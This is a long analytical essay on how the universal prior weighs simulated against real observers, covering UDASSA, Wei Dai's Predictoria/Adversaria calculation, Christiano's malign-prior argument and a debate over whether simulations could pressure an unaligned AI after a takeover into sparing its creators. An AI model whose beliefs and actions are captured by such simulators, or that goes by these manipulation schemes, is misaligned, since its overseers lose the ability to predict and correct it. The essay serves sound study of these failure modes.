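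Extra copies add weight to the simulated explanation only if they occupy places where a random pointer would otherwise have landed on rock, gas or someone else's data. Their location can easily matter more than their number. One simulation in a place with a 300-bit pointer has about $2^{60}$ times the weight of a trillion simulations at 400 bits each. Since $q_{sim}$ can't exceed 1, the simulations' advantage over an original at 400 bits in the same universe can't exceed 400 bits, however many copies the simulators run.

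Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, which he first drafted in 2014, writes the number of copies and their pointers as separate factors. He builds on a proposal by Hutter that a complete theory must describe both the universe and how to extract an observer's experience from it. If S is the set of simulated human mind-states and R the set of real ones, all in the same universe, the odds are about

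$$\frac{|S|}{|R|}\times\frac{\text{average pointer weight in }S}{\text{average pointer weight in }R}$$

Leuenberger calls the average a "substrate dependent factor", because a program that reads a mind off a biological brain may differ greatly in length from one that reads it off a processor. He concludes that Bostrom's three options are a false trilemma. If civilisations run a billion simulations for every original history, but reading a mind off a processor takes a program 40 bits longer, the odds of being simulated are $10^9\times 2^{-40}$, or roughly 1 to 1,100, and none of Bostrom's three options is true.

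That refutes the argument only for someone who accepts this way of weighting. Bostrom's indifference principle gives every mind the same weight. Leuenberger also does not estimate the factor, which could favour the simulators. A computer might store a camera's frames in a tidy block that is much easier to describe than a pattern of charges in a real camera. He dismisses an earlier figure by Özkural, who put the probability of the simulation hypothesis at $2^{-99000}$ because of the complexity of the agent who made the simulation. A program would need those bits only if it had to describe that agent explicitly, which it doesn't if the agent evolves from simple physics.

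### Arguments from the sheer number of simulations

Jacob Cannell's *Dreams of AIXI* (2010) is an earlier attempt to connect AIXI with the simulation argument, and it does not use pointers. Cannell starts from the fact that AIXI predicts by running every program that fits its data. He infers that any intelligence near the theoretical limit will run detailed simulations of universes, whatever its goals, because simulation is the core of intelligence. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, which he considers a reasonable assumption, a universe like ours leads to a vast hierarchy of universes simulated inside one another. He concludes that we should be almost certain we are in one of these simulations.

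Cannell uses AIXI's preference for short programs to describe how future intelligences would think and to argue that our universe probably has a compact description. But he works out where we are in the hierarchy of simulations by counting, without applying that preference. If a simulation nested ten levels deep needs a pointer that names its place at every level, the length of that pointer cancels most of the weight that simulations gain from branching.

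A commenter on the essay objected to the premise about computing power. Listing every program of n bits takes memory that grows exponentially with n, and our universe limits both the information and the time available to anyone inside it, so no one here could find a whole universe by brute-force search. The simulators would have to live under very different physics or be running something much less detailed than a universe. This weakens Cannell's claim that every advanced intelligence routinely simulates universes. But simulators who want to reproduce one particular courtyard don't need to search through all programs.

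*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) extends Bostrom's count to every possible civilisation. Under its "Universal Simulation Argument", either we are in a simulation, or simulations are absent or extremely rare in the whole universe, or in the multiverse if there is one. Humanity's extinction would no longer help us avoid the conclusion that we are simulated, because aliens could still simulate us. They might simulate many possible civilisations to estimate how common each kind is and to work out why they see no others.

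To support this they propose an "Occam's Razor for simulations", according to which the worlds that dominate are those that produce an observation with the simplest computations or with the least time or energy. For example, most people have seen nuclear explosions only on film, and showing a film takes much less energy than an explosion. But the universal prior gives more weight only to simpler computations, regardless of how much time or energy they take. Using less time or energy could still help indirectly by letting a civilisation run more simulations, provided that they don't all need serial numbers.

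Turchin and colleagues recognize that counting has its own problems. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many real and simulated worlds, so they suggest counting only within the observable universe. They also consider slicing a computer's circuits lengthwise to make two thinner computers, each running the same mind. If that doubled the number of minds, the count would depend on an arbitrary choice about where one computer ends and the next begins. They propose weighting each mind by the energy its computation uses. A simulation a million times more efficient than a brain would then get a millionth of the brain's weight, but a billion such simulations would still outweigh one brain by 1,000 to 1.

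### Weighting observers by their descriptions

UDASSA deals with both problems by weighting observers. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* defines it as the universal distribution (another name for the universal prior) plus the "absolute self selection assumption". This means the probability you assign to being a given observer-moment should be proportional to the chance that a random program outputs it. According to the *UDASSA* entry on Issa Rice's wiki, Wei Dai proposed the idea on an internet mailing list, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

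Christiano's *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* suggests applying the simplicity prior directly to experiences, so that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of specifying it. People typically use simplicity only to choose a universe, then switch to another method, such as counting, to decide who they are in it.

To see how this handles infinity, imagine an endless corridor of identical rooms, each with an identical occupant. Equal probabilities for infinitely many occupants can't add up to 1. But suppose the pointer to each room is its number in a standard prefix-free code, which takes 1 bit for room 1, 3 bits each for rooms 2 and 3, 5 bits each for rooms 4 to 7, and so on. Room 1 then gets a weight of 1/2, the next two rooms share 1/4, the next four share 1/8, and the weights of all the rooms add up to exactly 1.

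The drawback is that the occupant of room 1 has four times the weight of the occupant of room 2, although their lives are identical. If both use UDASSA to bet on their room number, both bet heavily on room 1, and the occupant of room 2 is certain to lose. A different code would favour a different room. Matolcsi quotes a friend who accepts UDASSA as saying that making the hottest object in the known universe was "surely a great benefit to our souls". Being close to something so conspicuous made us easier to specify. Matolcsi finds this very strange, but he has no better way to weight observers in an infinite universe.

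Wei Dai himself has abandoned UDASSA in favor of updateless decision theory, which evaluates a whole policy across all the situations in which it might apply, without first determining which of them the agent is in. A universal predictor can't make the same switch, because it has to output a probability for the next bit. If its shortest programs consist of a universe and a pointer, it treats its own location much as UDASSA would.

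Matolcsi argues that the counting version and the description-length version are really the same argument. In the counting version, simulators run so many simulations that they outnumber base reality, while in the description-length version they may run only one, but in a place in their universe that is very easy to describe. He believes the rest of the argument is the same, and that talk of the Solomonoff prior has mostly distracted people from a simple point.

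Leuenberger's formula shows in what sense this is right. Both versions concern the product of the number of simulations and their average weight. A trillion simulations at the same pointer length as the original give odds of about a trillion to one, and so does a single simulation with a pointer 40 bits shorter. But establishing one of these facts doesn't establish the other. A large universe gives simulators room for more copies, but it may have complicated physics, or only remote places to put them. If the copies need numbering, the counting version gives odds of a trillion to one, while the description version gives even odds for the same simulators.

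### Predictoria and Adversaria

Wei Dai also set out the most explicit calculation in favour of the simulators, which Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes in full. The reasoner lives in a universe called Predictoria, and its possible simulators live in another called Adversaria. Wei Dai assumes for simplicity that both universes are deterministic and share the same laws of physics, though they may have started differently. Adversaria's inhabitants have colonised their universe and run a trillion simulations of Predictoria in parallel. Each simulation is a full-scale physical reconstruction, with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events.

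The two explanations have lengths

$$\ell_{real}=K(\text{physics})+K(\text{start of Predictoria})+K(\text{pointer to Predictoria})$$

$$\ell_{sim}=K(\text{physics})+K(\text{start of Adversaria})+K(\text{pointer to a simulation})$$

with each part described given the ones before it. The physics cancels. Wei Dai takes the remaining parts to be about equally long, so that each simulation has roughly the same weight as the real Predictoria, and a trillion of them outweigh it by about a trillion to one. Adversaria's computers, nanobots and plans don't lengthen its program, because they all arise from running the physics forward.

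Not every civilisation would become an Adversaria, but Wei Dai argues that the number of simulations more than makes up for this, as long as advanced civilisations fairly commonly run them. If only one in a million did, the odds would fall from a trillion to one to a million to one.

His use of full-scale reconstructions matters because a pointer that works by coordinates needs about as many bits to locate one planet-sized object as another. A trillion rebuilt planets can therefore have a trillion pointers of about the same length as the original's, using coordinates that would otherwise have pointed to empty space or bare rock. A pointer to a simulation inside a computer must also specify which part of the computer to read and how to decode it. If that takes 50 more bits, a trillion copies are no longer enough, and the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real Predictoria.

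Wyeth, who considers simulators whose physics may differ from ours, at first rejected the argument. A pointer into Adversaria must still specify which planet or predictor the simulation is about, so he thought the simulated explanation had to contain everything in the unsimulated one, plus Adversaria's physics. He changed his mind because Adversaria's inhabitants would only care about influencing decision makers. An ordinary pointer into Predictoria could land in a star or a dust cloud, so the unsimulated explanation needs extra bits to specify that the data come from sensors attached to a robot or a brain. The simulated explanation doesn't need those bits, because Adversaria's inhabitants have already ruled out the stars and the dust.

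Suppose it takes 400 bits to pick our camera out of everything in our universe, with 150 specifying that it is an instrument feeding an important decision and 250 specifying which one. The simulated explanation needs only the 250, plus a description of our universe about as long as before. If Adversaria's own physics, starting conditions and the place to read the output take 120 bits, the simulated explanation is 30 bits shorter and the odds are about a billion to one in its favour. If they take 220 bits, it is 70 bits longer and the reasoner can practically ignore it. Wyeth says he can't tell which explanation is longer, but he argues that the simulated one can't be shorter by many bits. Adversaria's physics produces intelligent life that fills its universe, so intelligence should be easy to describe given that physics, and a description of intelligence would also shorten the unsimulated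 explanation's pointer to our planet.

His list of what the argument demands is long. Adversaria must meet these conditions:

- It has to be computationally simple, since every extra bit of physics halves its weight.
- Intelligent life has to evolve there. If the program had to include a definition of intelligence, it would be simpler to use that definition to find the predictor in Predictoria directly.
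- Evolution probably has to be fairly quick, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. Wyeth credits this point to Abram Demski. One could shorten the pointer by telling it to wait for intelligent life, but that brings back the definition.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes with which they have no physical contact. Wyeth suspects that this would be a philosophical mistake on their part.
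- They need a lot of accessible computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with other would-be simulators, who could be hard for them to reason about.

Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators would have to run far more simulations to include it. Its predictor must also be able to reason about Adversaria, which is probably difficult and can only be done approximately.

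Slow evolution and complicated physics add bits to a particular Adversaria, while indifference to other universes removes its simulations. The odds formula sums over all possible universes, though, so the argument needs only one simple universe that meets every condition. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he concludes that even an Adversaria that met every condition wouldn't drastically beat the alternatives at first, and would lose weight over time.

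### Simulators who choose where to write

Xu's essay expands on a 2016 argument by Christiano in which simulators deliberately try to influence the universal prior's predictions. Life may eventually control most of a simple universe. Its inhabitants could then work out which places the shortest pointers read, and write there the data that someone in another universe is feeding to the universal prior to make an important decision. The ordinary explanation spreads its pointer weight over everything in a universe, most of which nobody will ever try to predict, while the simulators can concentrate all of theirs on the decisions they want to influence. Christiano thought it plausible that, among programs that do anything interesting, the simulators would start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight. That corresponds to only 20 to 30 bits of description length, whereas pointing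 at one particular camera may take hundreds.

One critic objected that the inhabitants of a program can't know what it outputs. They can't observe which part of their universe the program reads, or whether it writes a 1 or a 0 when it finds a certain pattern there, so their attempts to send a message would be no better than guesses. Christiano answered that they don't need to know. They can write the same data in many places, such as the pattern of the largest structures or the most energetic events in their universe. If a program reads one of those places with 0 and 1 swapped, its output fails to match the data, so the program is ruled out and adds no weight to the unsimulated explanation. The simulators come out ahead if the rules that read the places they control have more total weight than the rule that reads one particular camera, which is also arbitrary. He supposed, for illustration,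 that a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of the possible output rules read the camera and $2^{-600}$ read the highest-energy events, which would put the simulators 400 bits ahead.

Christiano picked those figures arbitrarily, and the critic's own guesses favor the unsimulated explanation. The critic guessed 96 bits for a universe in which life evolves, finds a channel it can control, decides to send useful data and eventually distorts them. A program without simulators that searches directly for data that matter to important decisions would take about 30 bits. It would have the simulators' advantage over an ordinary pointer, without any deliberate deception. Christiano replied that signals built to be noticed should be easier to specify than important decisions. If he is right, that would reverse the comparison, but neither of them had a way to measure the description lengths.

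Xu estimates the sizes of some of the parts, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, as the simulators' universe. The shortest version of its rules that he found contains about 4 bytes of information. He allows 8 bytes for an initial pattern that gives rise to intelligent life and 2 for the instruction to read a certain cell at regular intervals, then rounds the total up to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The 8-byte figure is the weakest part of this estimate, because it depends on a suitable pattern fitting into an eight-by-eight square, and Xu says he is no expert. His overall range is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

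He compares this with the information the reasoner has about its own situation, including that it is using the universal prior to make an important decision. He estimates that information at a megabyte or more, and infers that any program that fits it must be at least a million bytes long, which leaves plenty of room to describe simulators. That doesn't follow, because a megabyte of observations from a lawful universe can have a description far shorter than a megabyte, which is why running the whole universe looked attractive in the first place. The simulators' 16 bytes, or 128 bits, should be compared with the bits they save on the pointer. Xu guesses that one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a language that suits the simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring all the other universes and decisions would save them 30 to 40 bits, which is less than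 the 128 bits needed to describe their universe. For the simulated explanation to be shorter, they would also have to save bits by ignoring the far more numerous places where nobody is predicting anything.

The choice of language could matter more than any of this. Enthusiasts competing to write the shortest programs have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. The gap between the shortest and the longest is 90 bytes, or 720 bits, compared with the 40 bits that a trillion equally accessible simulations would add. Xu uses the shortest version because simulators can concentrate on reasoners whose language gives the simulators' universe a short description. A reasoner with a different language might then be at little risk from them, even if it had seen the same data.

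## How closely simulators must match what the reasoner has observed

If simulators put one extra pigeon in the courtyard, their simulation no longer matches what the reasoner has observed, and the program that contains it is ruled out, however short it is. The formula for the odds counts only records that match, but it doesn't show how often simulators would produce one.

### Books that nobody will remember

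The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this problem for the human version of the argument. Suppose that historians in the far future run billions of simulations of our century. Nobody recorded which books were on your shelf, so the simulated people have other books. Only one person in this story sees exactly your books, and that person is not simulated. You can therefore rule out being simulated by looking at your shelf, even though Bostrom's count suggests that you are probably one of the simulated people.

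Carlsmith compares two simpler cases. You wake up in a white room and read on a sign that Bob has created nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, all in rooms like yours. If everyone has a different random number written on their hand, your number is no evidence about whether you are simulated, and you should be about 90% confident that you are. If the sign adds that the nine simulated people are all squids with tentacles, you can look at your arms and conclude that you are not simulated. Our usual story about the future is closer to the squid case, because the simulated people it describes don't see what we see.

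Still, he thinks the bookshelf is a bad reason for confidence. In a thought experiment, a scientist is about to press a button that creates nine simulations of her present experience. If the copies are exact, she should be about 90% confident that she is one of them. Now suppose her scanner can't reproduce the random specks of light in her visual field. She could reason that no copy will ever see the specks she sees, so she must be the original. If a student then left her a note saying that he had fixed the scanner, she would have to go from near certainty that she was the original to 90% confidence that she wasn't, and it seems absurd for the specks to make that much difference.

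Carlsmith's solution is to argue from many stories instead of one. Anyone who finds the usual story plausible should also give weight to stories with the same structure but different details. In some of these stories, the original person had different books from yours, and one of the simulated people has the same books as you.

Suppose a shelf can have 512 equally likely arrangements, and simulators run ten simulations for each original person, choosing every arrangement at random. It is unlikely that even one of the ten simulated people sees the arrangement you see. But the original person has only a 1/512 chance of seeing it, while the expected number of simulated people who see it is 10/512. If everyone counts equally, the odds that you are simulated are ten to one, just as they were before you looked at the shelf.

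Carlsmith is wary of this version too, because it needs a way to decide which stories are similar enough to count, and because a far-fetched story with an enormous number of simulations might outweigh everything else. The universal prior settles the first worry. Beyond that, it matters how often simulators would produce exactly the data the reasoner has.

### The argument over N bits

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposed that a future civilisation simulate young AIs and reward those that spare their creators, much as Nelson had suggested. A long argument followed in the comments about how closely the simulations must match what the AI has observed. Most participants assumed that quantum physics makes history split constantly into branches, each with a weight that works like a probability. On that assumption, the civilisation that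 survives to run simulations is in a different branch from the AI it wants to influence, so it has to guess what that AI is like.

Nate Soares thought this guess would ruin the plan. People whose history matches ours closely enough to know the AI's exact code are mostly dead, because the AI has taken over by then. Survivors in more distant branches can only sample from a distribution of AIs they find plausible. A distribution's entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome, so $2^N$ equally likely outcomes have N bits of entropy.

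Matolcsi answered with a thought experiment in which there are only two AIs. One lives in the real world and wants paperclips. The other lives in an alien simulation with very different surroundings and wants corkscrews. God tells both that one of them is simulated. If the simulated AI gives up a planet, it will receive ten real ones. If the real AI gives up a planet, it gets nothing in return. Matolcsi expected both to give up the planet, although neither is a copy of the other. The simulators only need an AI that can't tell which of the two it is.

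Soares argued that God's announcement is misleading because it suggests to the AIs that they are about equally likely to be real, whereas a real AI would have to work out the chances from what it sees. If the hypothesis that it lives in an ordinary branch has probability $p$, he argued, the hypothesis that it is in a particular simulation has a probability of about $p\cdot 2^{-N}$, where $N$ is the entropy of the simulators' distribution. Simulators would need to run about $2^N$ simulations to make the two cases equally likely, and nobody can give that many AIs ten planets each. The commenter habryka similarly argued that an AI with a good prior should be able to judge whether it is the kind of AI that would exist in base reality, and that simulators can change that prior only by using a lot of resources.

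Matolcsi replied that the unsimulated explanation has the same problem. The AI knows that gravity is 9.8 m/s², that its makers have two eyes and that one of them is called Sam Altman. Such facts might be very improbable in base reality too, and specifying each one takes as many bits there as in a simulation. In his example, evolved life aligns its AI in half of all branches, and each successful civilisation runs two simulations of a takeover, so there are two simulated takeovers for each real one. An AI that has just taken over and knows only this should think it has a 2/3 chance of being simulated, and learning the value of gravity shouldn't change that.

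To see how much depends on this, take N = 200 and a trillion simulations, and suppose that the two explanations are otherwise equally long. If the 200 bits count only against the simulated explanation, the odds that the AI is simulated are

$$10^{12}\times 2^{-200}\approx 6\times 10^{-49}$$

or about $1.6\times 10^{48}$ to one against. If they count against both explanations, the odds are

$$\frac{10^{12}\times 2^{-200}}{2^{-200}}=10^{12}$$

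or a trillion to one in favour.

### If the AI is a Solomonoff inductor

The commenter dxu objected that Matolcsi's reply fails for a Solomonoff inductor, a reasoner that predicts with the universal prior. Some programs that fit the reasoner's observations compute the branching universe and read the observations from one of the branches. Others also compute the universe, but then find a branch with a spacefaring civilisation and a particular simulation inside it. The extra step makes these programs longer. There are also more of them, but dxu didn't think this would compensate, because the simulations come later, when there are exponentially more branches to choose from, and very few of those branches contain a simulation that exactly reproduces the reasoner's observations. Soares endorsed this objection.

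The extra step is real, and Wei Dai's calculation accounts for it through the additional length of the pointer to a simulation. The growing number of branches is less of a problem than dxu suggests. When a branch splits into a thousand, each new branch has on average a thousandth of the original's weight, so together they still have all of it, and any branch that contains a matching simulation counts. Some branches contain nobody able and willing to run simulations, which reduces the simulators' weight, but Wei Dai's calculation accounts for that too.

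Both the simulated and unsimulated explanations have to account for the exact match. The unsimulated program, too, has to specify the branch in which gravity, eyes and Sam Altman turned out as observed. dxu is right that a simulated explanation usually takes more bits, but the N bits of detail don't necessarily contribute to that difference.

### What remains when both sides pay

Let R be the odds of being simulated for a reasoner that knows only its general situation, for example that it is a young AI on a planet that has not yet spread into space. Let P(x) be the chance that an unsimulated reasoner in this situation has exactly the data x, and let Q(x) be the chance that a simulated one does. Both are averages over all the branches and universes that the prior includes. After the reasoner observes x, Bayes's rule gives

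$$\text{odds}=R\times\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

Soares's expression $p\cdot 2^{-N}$ sets Q(x) to $2^{-200}$ but in effect leaves P(x) at 1. Matolcsi's reply sets both to $2^{-200}$, so they cancel. Neither assumption holds in general, because the simulators' distribution Q may differ from nature's distribution P. If $Q(x)=2^{-230}$ and $P(x)=2^{-200}$, the penalty is 30 bits, which reduces odds of a trillion to one in favor of simulation to about 930 to one.

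The penalty for a given x is $\log_2 (P(x)/Q(x))$ bits, which can be negative if the simulators happen to favour x. Its average over the data that nature produces is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the simulators produce every record exactly as often as nature does. It can also be written as a difference:

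$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)}\;-\;\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}$$

The first sum, called the cross-entropy, is the average code length of the data under the simulators' distribution. The second is nature's own entropy. At one point in the exchange, Soares defined N as the cross-entropy, which leaves out the second sum. In his earliest comment on the subject, he had asked a better question, namely how much more entropy the simulators' distribution has than nature's.

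He thought the excess would be large, and compared the problem to gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has long since spread out. It is easy to make up a plausible arrangement of the particles, but much harder to make up one that would return to the corner if physics ran backwards, as the real arrangement would. He also pictured real histories as thin curves drawn on a disk, with simulators able to aim only at the disk. Suppose the curves contain $2^{200}$ equally likely points and the disk contains $2^{250}$. A reasoner on a curve then has $Q(x)/P(x)=2^{-50}$, and even with a trillion simulations, the odds are about 1,100 to one against it being simulated.

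Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that independent judges would side with him. Soares changed his mind while they were working out the terms. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he called his argument about concentrating on real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect". Simulators are part of physics, so whatever they choose to run exists in an ordinary branch, even if they were very unsure what to choose. He also accepted that an AI should take the simulators' offer if it can't distinguish its situation from a simulated one. He still expected most buyers of a doomed civilisation to be nearby aliens with their own motives.

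dxu was not persuaded. Suppose that one branch contains a real AI with certain data, and that no simulator in any branch ever ran a simulation with exactly those data. A Solomonoff inductor in that position would correctly conclude that it is not simulated.

That is true, since Q(x) is then zero. But the match can be in a different branch from the real AI, and most branches can lack one. If every branch contains a trillion simulations drawn at random from $2^{200}$ equally likely records, about one branch in $1.6\times10^{48}$ contains a simulation with the data x. If every branch also contains one unsimulated AI, with data drawn at random from the same records, only one branch in $1.6\times10^{60}$ has an unsimulated AI with the data x. The ratio of simulated to unsimulated AIs with those data is again a trillion to one. dxu's case describes almost every branch, as the squid case does in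 Carlsmith's argument, but the prior adds up the weight of all branches.

The sum works only if the simulators' choices vary from branch to branch. If every civilisation used the same list of a trillion records, a reasoner whose data were not on the list could be sure it was not in one of their simulations. Simulators could avoid this by choosing records with a quantum coin, which lands differently in different branches.

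### What simulators could do about the penalty

Simulators reduce the penalty by bringing Q closer to P. Running our physics forward from its beginning would do this, because simulated histories would then occur with the same frequencies as real ones. Starting later from a made-up state takes less computation but doesn't solve the problem. In Soares's example, simulators can run ten minutes of movement from an invented arrangement of the gas, but the gas still won't have come from the corner.

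Simulators could also sample histories from nature. Matolcsi suggested setting aside physical planets where life evolves and builds AI while tiny robots watch. Fake stars would hide what the simulators are doing with the real ones. Soares suggested finding aliens who evolved independently and waiting until they were about to launch an AI. Histories on such planets follow the natural distribution. But the reasoner's data include whatever it sees in the sky, so the fake stars have to be accurate too.

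Historical records need not raise Q(x). Suppose that the simulators guess 50 of the 200 bits and take the other 150 from their records. If the recorded bits agree with x, each simulation matches x with probability $2^{-50}$. But only a fraction $2^{-150}$ of simulators come from a history in which those bits agree with x, so Q(x), averaged over all simulators, is still $2^{-200}$. Similarly, historians who have no record of your bookshelf but fill it with books in the right proportions do no worse than historians who have a record.

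The simulators' probabilities add up to 1, so the average of Q/P over unsimulated reasoners can't exceed 1. If they simulate only reasoners who face important decisions, as in Xu's estimate, Q/P rises for those reasoners and falls to zero for the rest.

### Simulators who know the target only roughly

Suppose the reasoner's data consist of 200 independent yes-or-no facts, each with a 90% chance of being a yes in nature. Simulators who know nothing about these chances and toss a fair coin for each fact have a $2^{-200}$ chance of matching any particular record. The facts have a total entropy of about 94 bits in nature, so the average penalty is about 106 bits. At that average, with a trillion simulations, the odds against being simulated are roughly $10^{20}$ to one.

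If the simulators instead believe that each fact has an 80% chance of being a yes, the penalty falls to about 0.053 bits per fact, or 10.6 bits in total. The odds are then about 650 million to one in favour of being simulated. The simulators need only fairly rough knowledge here, and they never have to find out which facts are true of this particular reasoner.

A small error adds up as the reasoner observes more. With 1,000 such facts the penalty is about 53 bits, and the odds become about 8,600 to one against. For any constant penalty per fact, however small, a long enough record outweighs even a trillion simulations. Simulators with a slightly wrong model of the world are therefore much more likely to capture a reasoner that has seen little than one with years of detailed observations.

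Soares guessed that a distant branch of humanity could use the resources of whole stars to refine its distribution and still have more than 50 bits of excess. He thought 1,000 bits was quite possible even for a mature superintelligence. The break-even point for a trillion simulations is about 40 bits. If his guesses apply to what the reasoner has observed, such simulators have practically no influence over a Solomonoff inductor unless R is far greater than a trillion.

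But P and Q describe the reasoner's data, which usually cover only part of the world's state. An ideal reasoner that has the position of every gas particle can in principle check whether the particles trace back to the corner. With only a thermometer reading, it can't distinguish real gas from invented gas, so the penalty is zero. Discarding detail never increases the average penalty. Simulators therefore need to get right only what the reasoner records, which for a camera is far less than the full state of the courtyard.

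Limited intelligence has a similar effect. dxu acknowledged that the objection relies on an inductor that can distinguish a perfect simulation from a very good one, which no bounded reasoner can do. A young AI may have data that an ideal reasoner would recognise as real or invented, but be unable to do the calculation itself. Real and invented data are then equally plausible to it, and its odds stay close to R. Matolcsi proposes that such AIs commit themselves before they become much smarter. A rough imitation might therefore be enough to capture a practical approximation of the universal predictor, even if the exact predictor would give that imitation almost no weight.

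## Whether an uneventful past counts against being simulated

Simulators who reproduce the courtyard perfectly have no influence on the reasoner unless it thinks they may intervene. If it expects an intervention at some pivotal moment and nothing happens, it should become less confident that it has simulators of this kind. The more likely the intervention was, the more its confidence should fall.

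Let q be the probability that simulators visibly intervene at a given pivotal moment. Nobody does so in an unsimulated world, so each quiet pivotal moment multiplies the odds of being simulated by 1 − q. After n of them,

$$\text{odds}_n=\text{odds}_0\times(1-q)^n$$

If simulators intervene at half of all pivotal moments, twenty such moments without an intervention cut the odds of being simulated by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million. Wei Dai's odds of a trillion to one in favor would fall to about even after forty moments without an intervention, and to about a million to one against after sixty.

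An uneventful moment is evidence against being simulated only if an intervention was likely then. If simulators intervene only when someone faces an important decision, a million ordinary afternoons don't change the odds. If simulators only watch, the probability of intervention, q, is 0 at every moment, so the reasoner can never rule them out from the lack of interventions, but they can't capture it either.

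### The cost of a confident prediction

Suppose the simulated explanations give an intervention a probability of 99.999% at every pivotal moment. They then give a quiet moment a probability of 1 in 100,000, so each one reduces their weight by $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 16.6 bits. Suppose also that a rival explanation that predicts no interventions starts 100 bits behind. After six quiet moments, the simulated explanations have lost 99.7 bits and lead by odds of 1.27 to 1. After the seventh, the odds are about 79,000 to 1 in favour of the rival. The reasoner was almost certain of an intervention before each of the first six moments, and gave one a probability of about 56% before the seventh.

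Simulators who intervene less often lose their lead more slowly. To compare them, add up the probabilities that the reasoner gives to interventions that never come, so that two forecasts of 50% count as one false alarm. For a lead of 100 bits:

| Chance of intervention at each pivotal moment | Bits lost per quiet moment | Quiet moments that use up the lead | False alarms in total |
|---|---|---|---|
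| 99.999% | 16.6 | 7 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 1% | 0.0145 | about 6,900 | 69 |

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) proves a limit on these errors for any deterministic sequence. If the correct explanation starts with a share $w$ of the weight, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong next observations add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$ over its whole life. For a share of $2^{-100}$, the limit is about 69.3. Simulators can therefore make the predictor give high probability to a few wrong observations or low probability to many.

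### Christiano's two regimes and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2015, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would learn from such failures. They were discussing *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment. The article describes a distant superintelligence that simulates so many AIs like ours that our AI concludes it is probably simulated too.

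Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, distinguished a weak version of this problem from a strong one. In the weak regime, the AI makes a small number of errors because of its beliefs about simulations. If people correct those errors, they can limit the total damage. He still called this a very hard constraint, because even a few errors must not be able to do serious harm. Every prediction system might make the same error at once and keep making it until a human stepped in.

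In the strong regime, the AI is about 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano thought this would be dire but classified it as a failure of learning. After wrongly predicting a hundred times that it is in a simulation, one would hope that the AI could learn the general principle that it isn't in one.

An AI that updated in the ordinary way would not make so many errors. A confidence of 99.999% means odds of about 100,000 to one. If simulators intervene half the time, seventeen moments without an intervention bring those odds to slightly below even. To make tens of thousands of errors, the AI would have to return to 99.999% after every such moment.

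Yudkowsky asked whether the belief was an error. If a distant superintelligence can influence an AI only when the AI correctly forecasts that the superintelligence will run millions of simulations, Yudkowsky would expect it to run them, because simulating an AI from before an intelligence explosion takes very little compute. Running none would take even less, but an AI with a good enough model of the superintelligence would predict this and not be influenced. So the simulations might exist, in which case the AI's belief would be true and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove it.

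Christiano answered that calling such beliefs "true" or "false" makes too many philosophical assumptions. He blamed the failure on the uniform prior over observers, which amounts to Bostrom's indifference principle. AIXI doesn't use this rule and, he said, competes with every predictor, including some quite simple ones that reject the simulation argument. He was willing to debate whether AIXI would put the chance of being in a simulation at 50% or 99.999%, but hoped everyone could agree that the figure would not have more than two dozen nines. Reaching such a figure would take a lead of roughly 90 bits.

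A program competes if it correctly predicts a quiet courtyard, even if it is wrong about why the courtyard is quiet. Any such program limits the false alarms. For example, a program could run the simulators' universe, find their simulation of the courtyard, and then follow the simulated physics as though nobody would ever touch it. If the instruction to ignore the simulators takes 100 bits, the false alarms add up to no more than about 69, even if the true, unsimulated explanation is thousands of bits longer than the simulated one.

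### Simulators who start again from an untouched history

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes Wei Dai's description of how simulators could stop each simulation some time after intervening in it and use the computers for a new one. The new simulation starts from an untouched copy of Predictoria's history. The people in it remember the same uneventful past as the people in the real Predictoria, so the explanation that they are simulated predicts that past as well as the explanation that they are real. Wei Dai concluded that the simulations' combined weight doesn't fall relative to the real Predictoria's, however long people go without seeing an intervention.

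If a reasoner counts observers, simulators can keep an uneventful past from counting against being simulated. Suppose they keep one untouched simulation running. Just before each pivotal moment, they make 200,000 copies of it and intervene in all the copies. At that moment, 200,002 reasoners have the same memories: one in each copy, one in the untouched simulation and the real one. A reasoner that considers itself equally likely to be any of them gives an intervention a probability of 99.999%. If it is the real one, nothing happens. At the next pivotal moment it remembers one more quiet moment, but so do the reasoners in 200,000 new copies, so its forecast is 99.999% again. The real reasoner keeps making this forecast even after being wrong at 10,000 pivotal moments in a row.

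Yudkowsky's question applies to this case, which is the strong regime. Each time, the forecast came true for 200,000 of the 200,002 reasoners who made it, so by that standard it was excellent. Only the real reasoner and the one in the untouched simulation were wrong every time.

The universal predictor gives weight to programs that output whole histories, which changes the forecast. A program that reads one of the copies made at the third pivotal moment outputs two quiet moments and then an intervention. Over 10,000 moments the simulators make two billion copies, and each gives a history that is quiet until an intervention at the moment the copy was made. Assume their pointers are all as long as the pointer to the real courtyard. At the first pivotal moment, all two billion histories still match the data, but only 200,000 of them contain an intervention at that point, so the forecast probability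 of an intervention is 1 in 10,000.

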